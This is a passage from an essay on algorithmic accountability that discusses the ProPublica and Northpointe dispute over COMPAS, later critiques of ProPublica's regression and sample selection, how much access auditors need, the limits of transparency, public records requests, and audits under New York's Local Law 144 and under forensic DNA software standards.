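In the dispute so far, both sides accepted the figures but disagreed about how to interpret them. Other disputes were about what an outsider can infer about how a system works, and some of the outsiders' conclusions were wrong.

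In Message Machine, ProPublica's study of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, the reporters wrote in one case that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election they learned that it had used donation history, which was correlated with age. "We slipped," Scott Klein told Diakopoulos, who included the mistake in his 2013 report as a warning. Diakopoulos wrote that reporters who cannot see an algorithm's inputs can only make statistically informed guesses about what it uses.

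ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores may contain a similar mistake. The regression, which found a racial gap in scores even after controlling for age and other factors, was important to ProPublica's case. When Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates, ProPublica cited the regression in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018; published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2020) that the regression handled age wrongly.

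Northpointe's documentation described the raw score, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the total by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues checked this by looking at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. If the documentation was right, these scores should have fallen in a straight line with age. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. A regression that fits a straight line to a curve misestimates the effect of being young, and because Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average than white defendants, some of that error can appear as an effect of race.

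The researchers then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict what remained. Adding race to their best-performing model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

But they were also working from outside, and they said that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. They didn't have the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use that feed into the general score. Northpointe objected that they had wrongly treated the published equation as the exact calculation, and they replied that anyone who read the company's own guide might do the same. The number of inputs is also in dispute. Rudin and colleagues wrote that COMPAS uses 137 variables, but equivant had said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*,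 a reply to an earlier paper, that most of the 137 measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

If Rudin and colleagues are right about age, ProPublica's evidence that COMPAS treats otherwise similar Black and white defendants differently does not hold. They also argued that the comparison of false positive rates fails because it ignores age and criminal history. This second argument is less convincing. They showed that a model using only age would look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the disparity is poor evidence that the formula uses race. But the false positive rates still measure how often COMPAS wrongly flagged defendants in each group, even if it flagged them because they were young.

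Barenstein, a government economist working independently, found a mistake in how ProPublica selected its sample. ProPublica wanted to follow each person for two years, and its records ended around 1 April 2016, so it should have dropped everyone scored after 1 April 2014. It dropped only those who had not reoffended. The 998 people it wrongly kept raised the measured two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

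| | Published data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Share of flagged Black defendants who reoffended | 63% | 55% |
| Share of flagged white defendants who reoffended | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. False negative rates barely changed either. The error did affect the measure Northpointe preferred, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, which was lower than either side had said. Northpointe had used the same data in its critique and missed the error. Researchers who tested their theories on the dataset for three years missed it too, possibly except Rudin and colleagues, who rebuilt their dataset from ProPublica's original database. Barenstein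 could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published its work.

A set of scores may also not show who is at fault. Diakopoulos recounts that Northpointe had calibrated one version of its tool for men and another for women, but Broward County used the men's version for both. An auditor who saw only the women's scores could easily have blamed the formula when the fault lay in the county's decision. Audits go out of date too. Google changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, by Diakopoulos's count, and even a formula that stays the same can become less accurate as the population changes. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a jail in New Mexico, gives this change in population as a reason to keep retesting such tools.

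### How much access an auditor needs

The Message Machine error and the argument over age both arose because the investigators could not choose the inputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define black-box access as the ability to put queries of one's own choosing to a system and observe the results. ProPublica had less access than that in both cases. With it, the reporters could have entered the same invented defendant at 25, 35 and 45 and measured the effect of age directly. They could also have given two imaginary supporters the same donation history but different ages, and seen whether the emails changed. To calculate false positive rates, they would still have needed court records showing whether real defendants reoffended.

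The computer scientists Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. When an auditor changes one input and the output changes, the auditor can confidently attribute the result to the system, whereas other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. The company does not have to hand over its code or data. The same test works after the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a different kind, and it costs less than the alternatives. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen, before anyone puts the system into use.

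Stephen Casper and colleagues took the stricter view in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur agree that it is not always enough. They write that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give an injured person what they need to seek a remedy. They would fill these gaps case by case, for instance by letting an auditor see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. They think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary.

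Rudin and colleagues would rather keep black boxes out of the courts entirely. They cite the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. Rodríguez found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Query access might have been enough here, since he could have entered the corrected form and compared the two results. Rudin and colleagues also argue more broadly that the secrecy has no benefit. Several studies, some using the Broward data, have found that simple models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as complicated ones, and a judge could calculate their scores without a calculator.

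Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs. The law would set a presumption, such as that a hiring tool does not discriminate, and a threshold of evidence for overturning it. Whoever challenges the presumption would carry the burden of proof, and how much access they need to meet it would be a statistical question. The threshold would also determine how often audits fail a sound system or pass a bad one, so lawmakers would face the same trade-off between errors that Diakopoulos identified in YouTube's copyright filter.

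## Why disclosure alone does not produce accountability

Auditors can get all the access they ask for, prove that a system does harm, and still change nothing if nobody acts on what they find. Mike Ananny, a communication scholar, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, built a general criticism of transparency around this problem. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018; first published online in 2016) challenged the assumptions that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and that knowing how it works is enough to govern it.

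They described ten limitations of transparency, which fall roughly into three groups:

| What the limitations concern | How transparency can fall short |
|---|---|
| Power | Powerful organisations may simply ignore what it reveals. It can harm people by exposing them. It can bury what matters under what does not. It leaves individuals to protect themselves through informed choices. Professionals can control what outsiders see to guard their own standing. |
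| Understanding | People may see a system without understanding it. Disclosure does not necessarily build trust. It can suggest a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. |
| Scale and change | Some systems are too complex for even their makers to explain. Systems also change, so a disclosure may describe one that no longer exists. |

Disclosure can leave a company's power over its users unchanged. Under public pressure, for example, some social media companies began publishing reports on how they moderate posts. But users whose posts disappeared often could not find out why or how to pursue the matter, according to *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*. The reports gave the public some information about the companies, but they gave those users nobody to question and no way to get a decision changed.

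A company can also hide information by releasing a great deal of it. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the personal data that Google and Facebook let users download. The files can be too large and too poorly formatted for an ordinary person to use. Google's privacy policy had a similar problem, because it was precise about what data the company collected but vague about what it did with them. Ananny and Crawford point out that an organisation may hide information this way on purpose. The files alone cannot prove a motive, though, since a company that never thought about its readers might produce the same ones.

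Even a readable disclosure may not help people much. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, cite experiments in which models designed to be easy to interpret did not improve their users' decisions. Felzmann and colleagues describe a more encouraging study, which explained Facebook's news feed to users in several ways. More than half of the participants had not known that an algorithm selected what they saw. The explanations made them more aware of it, but had little effect on whether they found its workings interpretable. For many users, then, the most useful disclosure may be that an algorithm is present, which was one of the five categories Diakopoulos published in 2016.

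The problems of scale and change would remain even if everyone understood what they saw. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit by a person or a bot, but it is far from clear who answers for a misleading passage that dozens of them have worked on, and whoever introduced the mistake may never have to justify it. Disclosures can also go out of date when a system changes. If a city publishes the weights in its fraud-detection model in January and retrains the model in June, someone it refuses benefits in July will be studying the wrong weights.

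Ananny and Crawford propose instead to hold a whole arrangement of people and technology to account, which means looking across a system as well as into it. For COMPAS, the arrangement would include the people who filled in each defendant's form, the judges who decided how much weight to give a score, and the Broward County officials who used the men's version of the tool for women.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave its workers no way to share information about the people who commissioned the work. Two researchers, Irani and Silberman, built Turkopticon so that workers could warn each other about those who behaved badly. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that the workers used it to act together for better jobs. This did not require Amazon to publish any code. The information mattered because it reached people who had a reason and a means to act on it.

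Examining a whole system, however, makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, because each person or organization an investigator includes gives the others someone else to blame. Accountability requires someone to answer, so the investigator still has to say who should answer for what.

### Who can use what an organisation discloses

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argued that an algorithm can be transparent only to an interested and critical audience. An organisation may share all its code, documents and procedures, but this achieves nothing if the people concerned cannot understand them. Kemper and Kolkman were sceptical of guidelines for the same reason. They noted that guidance on the proper use of models had been around since at least 1990, yet in 2012 the British government cancelled the West Coast rail franchise because of mistakes in its bidding process.

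Kemper and Kolkman drew on glitch studies, which examines digital errors because they make people notice technology they normally take for granted. Diakopoulos similarly advises reporters to look for results that break an expectation. These reporters are also the kind of critical audience Kemper and Kolkman wanted. Allstate's list of proposed prices would have meant little to most of its customers, but The Markup's reporters knew how to analyse it.

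Kemper and Kolkman's argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how much difference an audience makes. They also leave open who the audience should be. A regulator with a few good statisticians could use a disclosure that the general public would not read, and unlike a newspaper, it could impose a penalty.

In a related argument, Joshua Kroll, Ed Felten and colleagues held in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. In a visa lottery, for example, the published program may draw names at random, but someone reading the code cannot rule out that officials repeated the draw until a friend won.

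Cryptography offers a remedy. Before applications open, the officials publish a commitment that fixes the program and its random starting number without revealing either. After the draw, they prove mathematically that this program and number produced the result, still without revealing them. The public then knows that the officials followed their rule, even though nobody outside has read the code, but it still does not know whether the rule was a good one.

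### How much of this applies to Diakopoulos

Diakopoulos had already made several of these points in 2013. He warned that companies would hold back details to protect their trade secrets and reputations, and that people who know what an algorithm measures may start to game it. He also thought an algorithm was much harder to explain than a dataset, which meant more work for both the writers and readers of the explanation. He wanted disclosures in plain language, with several levels of detail, tied to the decisions users face. He proposed testing algorithms from outside when organisations had no incentive to disclose anything.

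Diakopoulos also did not expect much from a legal duty to disclose unless someone enforced it. A 2007 US law required federal agencies to report on their data mining. In its report for 2012, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that it had not used or developed any data mining in that period. Edward Snowden leaked documents about data mining at the National Security Agency that conflicted with this report. Diakopoulos concluded that outside watchdogs were as important as ever.

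In 2016, Diakopoulos called disclosing full source code overkill in most cases and described corporate disclosure as "strategic impression management". But he thought some fears that disclosure would help people game a system were unfounded, because people cannot game a criterion they have no control over. He also thought it would be a good result if credit agencies published their criteria and everyone "gamed" them by managing money responsibly.

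The criticism about individual choice does apply to Diakopoulos. In 2013 he wrote that the aim of any transparency policy was to help people make more informed decisions when they vote, buy a product or use an algorithm. That aim assumes people have an alternative. Felzmann and colleagues point out that someone who relies on Google, Apple or Amazon across many devices may be unable to refuse one service without impairing the others. A defendant has even less choice about a COMPAS score. Diakopoulos offered a partial answer in 2016, when he proposed that companies let users inspect, dispute and correct wrong labels in their data, which would give users some power even when they have no alternative.

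Others objected to the emphasis on openness. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks prepared for a round table at the European Parliament, danah boyd (2016) argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the real politics at stake. Johnson, in *Algorithmic accountability in the making*, called the focus on algorithms and their opacity too narrow. She treats accountability as a social practice that depends on shared norms and sanctions and is meant to constrain power.

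Diakopoulos could agree with Johnson without giving up much, since he too defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. But most of his practical advice is about how to get an account from an organisation, and he offers much less on what should happen next. A black-box audit can reveal what a company would rather hide, but like a voluntary disclosure, it cannot make a court or a legislature act on it.

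Diakopoulos's later work refined the disclosures. In *Enabling Accountability of Algorithmic Media*, Diakopoulos (2017) treated transparency as a "constructive and critical lens". A publisher can use his list of possible disclosures constructively, to decide what to reveal about a news bot, and an outsider can use it critically, to question what someone else has revealed. He tried the critical use on journalism itself, including a statistical investigation by BuzzFeed News into match-fixing in tennis. This is a fair response to the problem of selective disclosure, because a blank category gives a reporter something to ask about, but it does not oblige anyone to answer.

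Diakopoulos and Koliska (2017), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media*, reported on focus groups apparently held at the 2015 Tow Center workshop. Participants identified many things that news organisations could disclose about the algorithms they use to produce and select news. They also identified obstacles, namely that organisations had little incentive to disclose and that readers might feel overwhelmed. The study shows what informed people considered possible, but it did not measure what newsrooms later published. The lack of incentives is a reason to doubt that they published much.

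A law can supply the missing incentive, but it may create new problems. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), a study of ride-hailing platforms and their drivers, warns that companies often choose how to measure what they report, so their figures may not follow a common standard. It adds that compulsory disclosure might make companies' pricing models converge, which would reduce competition.

### What records requests produced

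Governments are a better test of disclosure than companies, because public records laws already require them to answer requests for information. Diakopoulos thought these laws were somewhat useful. The US Federal Highway Administration tried to withhold the algorithm behind its safety ratings for carriers, but in 1992 a court ordered it to reveal how it weighted the factors. He also knew of at least one request that had forced an agency to release source code. But a trade secret exemption lets federal agencies withhold software bought from outside vendors. Some government programs are also so old that a reporter who obtained the code might need antique hardware to run it.

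The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested open-records laws more systematically in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They filed 42 requests in 23 states about six programs that state and local governments used to make predictions. They wanted to learn what policy judgements each program contained and whether it was useful and fair, but in almost every case they did not get enough information to tell.

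Brauneis and Goodman concluded that companies' claims of trade secrecy were an obstacle to disclosure, but not the biggest one. Often the agencies had never created or obtained the records needed to answer questions about their algorithms. In a passage that Murray-Rust and colleagues quote, the missing information includes the public purpose of an algorithm, the contract terms on who owns the data, and any plans to check that the program works. An agency that has no plans to check its program cannot disclose any, and it probably does not know how well the program performs.

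These results support Diakopoulos's complaint that records laws do not make agencies create anything new. The Freedom of Information Processing Act he proposed would have let Brauneis and Goodman find out how a program treated different people, but not what the agency was trying to achieve, so they would still have had trouble judging whether the program succeeded. Their recommendations began with record-keeping. They wanted governments to write down their objectives and the results of their checks, and contractors to give agencies enough information about how they developed a program.

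### Audits that meet the rules

New York City went beyond disclosure and required audits with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

The employers that published nothing may not have broken the law. They may have used no software that it covers, or exercised their substantial discretion to decide that their software fell outside its scope. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart from a violation. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, cite this research, along with work suggesting that an audit could satisfy the New York law and still assess bias incompletely.

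Their own study concerns software that crime laboratories use to analyse DNA, often from samples that mix several people's DNA. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two hypotheses, for instance that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA or that three strangers did. An analyst must estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and this estimate can change the result considerably. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

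A laboratory has to test such a program before using it in real cases. Since 2020, an American standard, ASB 018, has set out what the tests should cover. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, although a laboratory that hopes to use a program is less independent than a newsroom investigating it. They checked five publicly available test reports against the standard's formal requirements and found that all five could pass. They then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and compared the same reports with those goals.

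The reports fell short at every stage. The standard was meant to cover the wider system in which people use the software, but the laboratories mainly measured the software's own performance. It was also meant to make laboratories restrict their use of a program where testing showed it failed, but the five laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the drafting of the standard, which leaves important terms undefined and often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" something, which they can do with little or no testing.

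Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers assessed the laboratories by their documents, so some laboratories may have tested more than they wrote down. But a judge deciding whether a jury should see the evidence may also have little more than the documents. In *US v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. An audit that meets a weak standard can therefore make a program look more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

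Better audits have given courts grounds to exclude the software's results. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts did so because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established in their own tests. The judges could rule without seeing the source code, but only because the laboratories had stated a limit.
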